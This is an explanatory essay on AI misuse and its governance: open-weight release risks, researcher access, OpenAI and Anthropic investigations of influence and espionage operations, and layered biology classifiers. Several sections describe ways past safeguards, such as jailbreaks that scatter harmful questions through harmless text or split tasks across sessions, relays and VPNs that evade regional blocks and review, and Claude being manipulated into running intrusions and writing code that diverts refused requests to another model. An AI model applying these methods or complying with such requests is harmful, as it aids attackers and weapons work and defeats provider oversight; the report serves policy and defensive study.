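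However, the argument from scrutiny applies less well to models than to ordinary open-source software, where someone who finds a flaw can publish a fix and users have an interest in installing it. A person who misuses a model has no interest in installing a version that refuses more often. Outside research on an open model can therefore make the next version safer and help honest users protect themselves, but the old version remains as useful to misusers as before.

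### How much harm a release adds

One way to weigh these benefits against the harms is to estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds. That depends on what the same person could do with a search engine, a hosted model or an older downloadable one, and on how well existing defences would cope.

The senators' note from a fake son does not seem very dangerous, since anyone can write one by hand in a few minutes. LLaMA would matter if it let a fraudster send thousands of convincing notes, each adapted to its target, but spam filters and banks' fraud checks would still catch some of them. The senators called LLaMA a significant increase in the sophistication of publicly available models and said it was easy to imagine spammers adopting it. They had no evidence that spammers had done so, though such evidence would have been hard to get without usage logs.

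Criminals could also use other models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool launched in 2023 for phishing and writing malware, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on data about malware. The research collective EleutherAI had published GPT-J in full before Meta announced LLaMA. For this kind of crime, the leak therefore added at most the harm that was possible with LLaMA but not with GPT-J.

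People made sexual deepfakes before Stable Diffusion. An article the senators cite counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos and found that 96 percent were pornographic. (The senators misreport this as the share of pornographic deepfakes that depict women.) But the release adds more harm here because making a fake with a downloaded image generator takes little more than typing a description, and victims have no equivalent of a spam filter.

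The senators acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud. LLaMA still added to the risk, because OpenAI could ban those users and tighten its safeguards afterwards, while nobody can stop a LLaMA user that way. A fair comparison between hosted and released models looks at how much harm someone can do before the provider stops them.

When the test is used to approve one release after another, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, each may pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Developers can't correct this later by withdrawing models, so they would need a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities as well as a comparison with models already available.

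Meta now has both open-weight and closed-weight models. *Meta Abandoned Open Source. Your Llama Stack Just Changed*, a blog post, reports that Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with closed weights and no public download. It quotes Bloomberg as describing a "strategic repositioning" towards commercially controlled products. The post's title overstates the change, since Llama's weights remain in circulation and Meta can't withdraw them. Meta can still decide model by model whether to release weights, and for Muse Spark it chose to keep the ability to identify, refuse and sanction misuse.

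### What researchers need from a model

LLaMA leaked from a programme for researchers, so it matters whether they needed the weights. To find out, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. The table shows how researchers got access to the models studied in those papers. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people want, interpretability research studies how they work inside, and robustness research studies how they cope with attacks and unfamiliar situations.

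| How they got access | Alignment papers | Evaluation papers | Interpretability papers | Robustness papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own organisation's model | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Open-source model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| API only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary API was evidently good enough for some evaluations, in which researchers send a model questions and study the answers. None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added others that cited those papers. It dates from April 2023 and records what researchers did with the access they had, which may differ from what they would have done with better access.

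In the interviews, seven researchers, all mainly academics, said that access could decide whether a project happened. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but couldn't do so without a practical way to fine-tune. Another described studying how models handle variables, as when a user says that x stands for a certain word and then keeps using x. The largest hosted models did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them to see how it worked.

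Bucknall and Trager divide the access researchers may want into five categories. One is sampling, which means sending prompts and receiving answers, perhaps with the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. Three others are fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internal numbers, and modifying those numbers while it runs. The last is background information, such as what data the developer used and whether smaller versions exist.

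Without that background information, one author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publishing that this was probably wrong. The provider could have prevented the mistake by disclosing how it trained the model, without releasing any weights.

Even research on a model's internals doesn't always require the weights. A researcher can train a probe, a small program that predicts something about the model from its internal activity, without seeing the exact numbers the probe works on. Researchers also switch off parts of a model to see what changes, and a provider could run that experiment on its own servers and return the result. An interface for this kind of research would be harder to build than a chat window, and it would have to allow for experiments its designers hadn't thought of, which a researcher with the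 weights can simply try.

Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that would start with simpler features: fine-tuning, word probabilities, better information about each model, access to related models of different sizes, and continued access to older versions. They leave inspection and modification out of these core features, but expect both to become more important if interpretability methods mature.

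Keeping old versions available conflicts with one of the provider's five powers. A provider that finds a dangerous fault will want to revise the model for everyone, but a scientist who reported the fault needs the old version to check the result. The provider could keep it for vetted researchers only, but would then have to maintain and secure an extra model for a small group that may not pay much.

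### When research looks like misuse

Researchers who test a hosted model's safeguards have to send requests that the model ought to refuse, and a monitoring system may not distinguish their requests from a criminal's. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that a developer enforcing its terms might suspend or close a researcher's account, and that few of the six offered an adequate way to appeal.

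Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the provider not to punish people who test its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Some developers already offered limited promises like this, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought these might still leave enough legal risk to scare researchers off. They also suggest a fast appeals process for researchers whose accounts a provider has closed.

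Criminals might claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can deal with this by attaching conditions, such as asking researchers to register in advance or requiring them to report dangerous findings to the provider within a set time. Someone who found a way past the safeguards and sold it would then have broken the conditions. A provider could still suspend an account while it checked, provided it restored the account quickly once it had confirmed the researcher's claim.

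Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, rate types of research access by the security risks they create. Ordinary queries rate high only for the risk that someone bypasses the safeguards. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and for accidental exposure, which is how they classify the LLaMA leak. Changing the internals rates high for four risks, including hidden tampering and access that lasts longer than it should, and they consider it the most dangerous type of access overall.

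The ratings come mostly from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The project had Google's support and covered only closed models, so it can't settle whether a developer should keep its weights private. It is more useful for deciding how to run a programme like Meta's without repeating the leak. Its suggestions include secure environments from which nobody can export files, records of each session, and passwords that expire automatically when a project ends. With these measures, an outside evaluator could examine the weights without holding a copy that might leak.

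Governments have started to ask for this sort of access, mainly for specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define how much is sufficient. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The American government has voluntary testing agreements with developers, although in 2025 it shifted the focus of the body responsible towards national security.

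None of that guarantees access for academics whose questions a developer might find awkward. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour projects that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They want policymakers to create a programme in which someone independent decides who gets access. The European Union's Digital Services Act already has something similar for large online platforms, and two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to request data from Microsoft on how the public uses its AI assistant Copilot. But this route covers only a platform's data, so researchers who want to study the inside of a hosted model still have to ask the company that runs it.

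## Finding and banning covert operators: influence campaigns and cyber-espionage

Meta's critics had to rely on journalists to learn what people did with LLaMA. A company that hosts its own model has a record of its users' conversations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who search these for covert operators, who sign up like any other customer and try to look like one. Some run covert influence operations, the kind of misuse OpenAI's early research focused on. Others break into computer networks to steal secrets for a government.

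OpenAI began publishing reports on such users in February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scam networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

### From a signal to a ban

An investigation may start when a classifier flags a request or an investigator notices something odd. It can also start when another company or a newspaper describes a campaign, because the provider can then search its own records for the same websites or false names.

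Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The posts led OpenAI to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. One of the ChatGPT users behind the posts also wrote for a German-language Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). A second user had made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, so investigators had another connection between the two users.

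Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. OpenAI thought these accounts were very likely run from Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They also told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which itself suggested that they were. OpenAI couldn't establish how the operators were related to the institute or to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute maintained it was a legitimate think tank.

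A provider can ban an account without settling any of this, since it only has to show that the user broke its rules. Deciding when to ban is harder. Banning the first account immediately alerts the operator, who may abandon the other accounts before investigators find them, but waiting lets the operator keep getting help from the model.

After a ban, the provider can adjust its classifiers to catch similar behaviour and pass on what it learned. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. When it banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, it also contacted victims.

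### A Russian front in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had caught two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. It named the Russian one Dark Clark. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report, the name comes from Mia Clark, an invented person whom the group presented as head of its Social Research Center.

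The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It recruited local people to interview experts and write reports, and OpenAI believes these recruits did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

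The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also meddled in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording of an official at the state water company saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

A stunt in Peru spread the furthest. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* reports that the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support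 for Bandera from entering the country.

### What a score of five means

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which researchers developed to measure how far an operation's material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The table simplifies the levels and lists OpenAI's ratings of its 2026 cases.

| Category | What it takes to reach it | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
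| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without catching on, or catches on within one | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms, with signs that real audiences are picking it up | Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Established media outlets carry it | Iranian articles |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians, repeat it or respond to it | Dark Clark |
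| 6 | It provokes a change in policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Dark Clark reached Category 5 because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on its fakes. It was the first operation in that category that OpenAI had disrupted since it began these reports. The case could have reached Category 6 if Poland had acted on the proposed entry ban. In 2024, no operation in an early OpenAI report scored above 2, according to The Record.

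This operation's rating does not show that AI has made propaganda much more effective, because the scale rates the whole operation and ChatGPT did only part of the work. The Russian users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors. They also used AI to make fake material, but that was a minority of the workload, and the centre's local employees seem to have written much of what it published. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI.

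The rating also depends partly on the word of operators whose job is to deceive. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators asked its models to find incidents "they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved". The Peruvian news report is good evidence that a school held an event about Bandera, but it can't show by itself that Russians arranged it, because an operator looking for something to take credit for would also have picked a real event. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the memos, though it treated the Peruvian affair as a Russian fake.

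### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists from Western countries and offered small and medium-sized outlets articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles at about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

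The false authors' outlets included the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up to post, and Middle East Monitor in Britain. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the authors in Middle East Monitor. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but said one had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian. These typically got likes, views and replies in the single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports ratings of Category 4 for the articles and Category 2 for the comments. So the operators did far better with the same model when they had to persuade a few editors than when they posted directly to the public.

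Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it gave them prose that sounded authentic enough for real outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. ChatGPT therefore probably contributed more to the Iranian articles than to Dark Clark, even though Dark Clark got the higher score.

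Editors themselves had some chance of catching the false authors. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public information about his account placed it in Iran, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a hired commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

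### Caught by their own paperwork

OpenAI learned a lot about both operations because the operators used ChatGPT for office work. The Russians' memos described what they had done, where, and how well it had supposedly worked. Some discussed employees' pay, hiring and firing, which persuaded OpenAI's investigators that the Russians controlled the Social Research Center and weren't just working for it. The users also asked about Politology, which reportedly took over influence work from the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, much more often than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI treated this as a sign of a connection but did not attribute the operation to Politology.

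A filter that only refuses harmful text would probably have missed most of this activity. Millions of people ask ChatGPT to tidy up a report for their boss, and a paragraph on staff salaries is harmless by itself. It becomes revealing when an investigator reads it beside a forged document from the same account. Linvill said the Russians' attempt to save themselves some work "helped get them caught".

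If OpenAI had only refused to write the forged documents, the operators could have written them by hand or tried another model, and OpenAI might never have heard of the centre. A provider that lets the conversations continue can learn about parts of an operation that did not involve its model. This also happened in the Burke Institute case, where ChatGPT had produced promotional posts and logos but none of the articles on the website.

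However, an operator can keep doing harm while the provider watches. Another week of Russian memos does little damage, but helping someone inside a hospital's network for even an hour longer could do a great deal. A provider therefore has much less reason to wait when it sees a model running commands on a victim's computers.

Publishing the findings also has a drawback, because operators who read about Dark Clark now know not to write memos in ChatGPT. Some will presumably write them without AI, or use an open-weight model on their own computers. But OpenAI had described many influence operations before this one, and these operators still trusted ChatGPT with their memos.

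### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic detected its best-known espionage case in mid-September 2025 and published an account of it in November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model that can write and run software on a user's computer, and connected it to publicly available tools for testing network security. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the model then ran commands, exploited flaws, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, with people stepping in only at a few key moments.

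The attackers manipulated Claude into doing work it should have refused, and they compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to discover and stop the campaign, but only after the attackers had harmed some of the victims.

Outsiders can check little of this. The certification company AI CERTs repeats Anthropic's finding that Claude Code carried out up to 90 percent of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers, whom it doesn't name, urge caution because independent validation has been limited. Their caution seems reasonable, since the best evidence for a figure like that is in Anthropic's own logs.

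Influence operations are easier to check than cyber-espionage because they have to publish something. After OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, a Fortune reporter called Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor listed on its website as an expert, who said she had no association with it. The list also included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

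A later espionage case has a little more outside support. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator had AI agents test the malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The operator reached some victims by tampering with hotel guest WiFi, a technique Microsoft had described in a July report. Anthropic also said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group. These overlaps make Anthropic's account of the campaign more credible, but they don't confirm what Claude did.

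### What 832 banned accounts had in common

GTG-1002 was exceptional, so it can't show how people usually misuse Claude for hacking. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture by analysing 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work.

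Guru and colleagues summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They found that 560 of the accounts (67.3 percent) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a breached network.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim could score zero. Adding them gives that person a score above zero. The score measures how worried Anthropic should be about a case, but it can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

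The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Neither the attacker's apparent skill nor the number of techniques predicted risk well. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude carry out one step after another with hardly any human help, which the catalogue of techniques doesn't cover.

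A classifier that looks for one alarming request, or counts how many kinds of attack someone asks about, could rate a curious amateur as a greater threat than a state-sponsored group. Anthropic says it is now developing ways to recognise long chains of automated actions, and that it blocks requests for some activities, such as developing ransomware, as they arrive.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found a subtle increase in requests for help inside networks that users had already entered, though the most common techniques hardly changed.

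The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned for this reason, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify their methods. A user who asked for one piece of malware and left would be less likely to be included than someone who spent weeks on an intrusion. The percentages therefore describe well-documented misuse that Anthropic caught, and may be quite wrong for misuse as a whole.

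### How much goes unseen

Nobody outside these companies can work out what share of covert operators they catch, and the companies probably don't know either. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it banned in October 2026. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Both companies also have some interest in publishing cases in which they banned someone.

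A few cases suggest how long an operator can last. The false journalists published for about fifteen months, though they may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month, accessing Claude only through API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist's software rotated the keys so that the attacks would blend in with the owners' ordinary use. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for roughly three weeks.

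Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and mentions the safeguards on them. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if the misuse had gone unnoticed.

Regional blocks don't keep determined operators out. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Dark Clark and Burke Institute operators got in through VPNs, as did the Iranian operators. The blocks may still deter less committed people. They also give investigators a small clue, because someone who prompts in Russian through a VPN could be evading a block. But people also use VPNs for many ordinary reasons.

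Banned operators can come back or go elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a probably Russian influence operation had returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which it apparently meant to make with other companies' models. Others may buy access through resellers or download an open-weight model. Banned operators lose time and whatever they had built around the account, which matters more to a group with an elaborate hacking system than to someone who wants help with an email.

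Exposure probably damages an influence operation more than the ban does. The Social Research Center could keep publishing its employees' work without ChatGPT, but would find it harder to recruit researchers who know that Russians run it. After the Iranian case, Middle East Monitor said it was reviewing how it handles submissions. But the effect of exposure varies. The fake journalist's posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR asked about them, and the Burke Institute responded to OpenAI's report by correcting the author credited on one copied article.

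### The cost in privacy

OpenAI could read the Russians' memos because it can read its users' conversations. Software has to scan many innocent conversations to find the few that involve misuse, and people then read some of them. Users now tell chatbots about their medical worries and their employers' secrets, so they have more to lose from this monitoring than AI Dungeon's players did.

An innocent user can also look suspicious. A Russian journalist who opposes the government but still lives in Moscow might use a VPN to reach ChatGPT, write about the war, and ask it to remove any trace of Russian from her English because she is afraid of being identified. Her behavior would resemble that of the Burke Institute's operators. An investigator could probably tell the difference by reading more of her conversations, but that is what she would least want anyone to do. If the provider mistook her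 for an operator and shared its findings with authorities, the harm to her could go beyond losing her account.

Investigations also expose people who never opened an account. The Dark Clark memos covered the pay and employment of people in Latin America who thought they had an ordinary research job. Anthropic learned that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, and that one was applying for work at a security company. When a thief uses a customer's stolen key, the thief's requests arrive through the same account as the customer's, so staff may have to read both to tell them apart.

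Deleting conversations sooner protects the privacy of all users, including covert operators. OpenAI keeps API customers' conversations for 30 days by default, so an investigator who first noticed a campaign in its fifteenth month would find only the last month of it, unless the accounts had been flagged earlier. ChatGPT, which the Russian and Iranian operators used, saves past conversations so that users can return to them, which also gives investigators a longer record. A provider could delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, but false alarms would then keep some innocent users' private messages on file.

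Some questions can be answered without knowing who the users are. Guru and colleagues reduced each account to a summary and then to a list of techniques, and anonymised the data before publishing totals. A provider could treat ordinary traffic similarly, using software to sort conversations into broad topics and showing staff only the totals unless a group looked suspicious. Staff would then read fewer people's conversations, but they would still have to examine individual accounts in a suspicious group, because the provider can't ban someone without knowing which account to close.

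## Refusing dangerous biology: the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

In biology, providers try to refuse harmful requests, because they can't take back a useful answer about making a virus more dangerous. By contrast, a provider can let a propagandist keep writing memos while it investigates.

The Anthropic report that described the Russian-speaking hacker came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report also included five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic's refusals worked largely as intended in two cases and hardly applied in the other three.

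### Layers of refusal

Anthropic trains Claude to decline harmful requests, but users can sometimes get round this with carefully written prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks over several sessions.

Classifiers add a second layer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for training them. The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes large numbers of example requests and answers of both kinds, and the classifier learns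 from them. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 design checks both the request and the answer, and it can cut the answer off while the model is still writing it.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a further layer of protection in Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm is less disruptive than an outright refusal would be, and Anthropic can make the classifier more sensitive.

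The last layer is follow-up on the account, which matters because a user can keep trying. Anthropic also monitors conversations after the fact and pays outsiders to report weaknesses. If a classifier caught 95 percent of attempts, each independently, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. But the classifier would probably also have flagged them a dozen or so times, which should bring the account to an investigator's attention.

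### Testing the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost every question in a field. A non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't judge whether the answers are right, so a jailbreak that works only sometimes is much less useful. Their example is an attacker who has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process less than 1 percent of the time.

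Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude's website.

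An improved version was much more practical. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without classifiers and less than 5 percent of the time with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. However, the human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence of security came from a different system than the one with the acceptable refusal rate.

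Anthropic later found ways past this design in testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful question through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but two of the attacks reduced this to 32 and 49 percent. The difference between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced the quality of the answers less.

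Their new system evaluates the question and answer together. It first applies a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to the model's internal activity as the model writes. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers the probe needs. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

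Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. It needed 3.5 percent as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

These results are encouraging, but one discovery is too few to give a reliable rate. Experts working outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Tests like these also can't measure how much misuse gets through in ordinary use.

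### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier flags far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones when dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous, and its classifier flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 9.5 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

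The provider could run a second check on the flagged conversations. If this check keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones, about 9 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones remain, so about one flag in twelve is now correct. The second check can be slower and more expensive per conversation than the first, because it covers about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

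The second check misses a few of the dangerous conversations that the first one caught. It also works this well only if the two checks make different mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about an anthrax vaccine, another may well flag it too. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less than two ordinary classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination performed so well.

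People still need to review the remaining 109 conversations if the provider wants to do more than refuse. Refusing all of them would inconvenience 100 innocent users, but banning those users or reporting them to the police could seriously harm them. A reviewer can also consider things a classifier may not see, such as where the user works and what else the account has been doing.

### The chikungunya application

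In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic notes that people would struggle to tell a deliberate release of chikungunya from a natural outbreak.

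The classifier blocked every exchange connected with these requests. Anthropic investigated anyway, because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but said the work would take place at a military research institute.

Investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through computers in the United States to get around the regional block. It also used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the scientists' conversations from later review.

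The platform's developers were less careful about their own conversations. To help build the platform, they used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that the zero-retention arrangement didn't cover. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from these conversations. In them, the developers mentioned academic customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. To keep those customers happy, the developers had built their own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

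Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Its customers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology requests to more permissive models because the developers had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

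The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit the results. The new documents emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions, whereas the application had proposed adding functions. A classifier that scores a document's wording could easily rate the later version as less dangerous, even if the laboratory work was the same.

The refusal denied the scientists Claude's help with the grant application, but outsiders can't judge how much this slowed them down because Anthropic did not name the competitor's model. The refusal was arguably more useful as a lead, which investigators followed from that one application to a platform with dozens of customers.

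### Resellers and missing records

Bans work poorly against resellers, which expect to lose accounts and can replace them. In another of the biology cases, a relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies also used by a group of accounts it had already banned.

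An account like this is hard to judge. Several questions about viruses might come from one worrying project or from several customers' ordinary ones, and closing the account cuts off everyone who uses it. The customers also take a risk. Anthropic says that such services often save conversations without their users' knowledge, and that resellers sell transcripts to laboratories that want to copy Claude's abilities. A scientist who uses a reseller to hide from Anthropic may therefore be giving unpublished research to the reseller and to whoever buys its transcripts.

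In June 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for requests to Fable so that it could detect misuse. Customers complained about this requirement. At the start of September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the model with zero data retention until a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. That system will keep conversations on cloud servers that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff will carry out any human review by default.

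This should suit a bank that worries about a rogue employee but doesn't want Anthropic to hold its records. It would be less useful against a customer like the chikungunya platform, whose operator would be reviewing its own activity, so how well it prevents misuse depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses the eligible customers. In its misuse report just over a week later, Anthropic listed data retention among the things it considered necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

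### What the other scientists asked for

In another case from May 2026, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research group probably had physical access to the virus. According to Anthropic, its classifiers prevented the researcher from using its stronger models for this work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic describes the models' contribution as mainly clerical. That seems to understate their help with data analysis and study design, though neither model can do biological research at an expert's level.

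One of the relay's dozen customers had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The same knowledge would also be useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that ability.

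Opus 5 also answers in Fable 5's place when Fable 5's biology classifier fires, so this fallback protects only against tasks that Opus 5 does badly. Opus 5 can evidently draft a grant application adequately.

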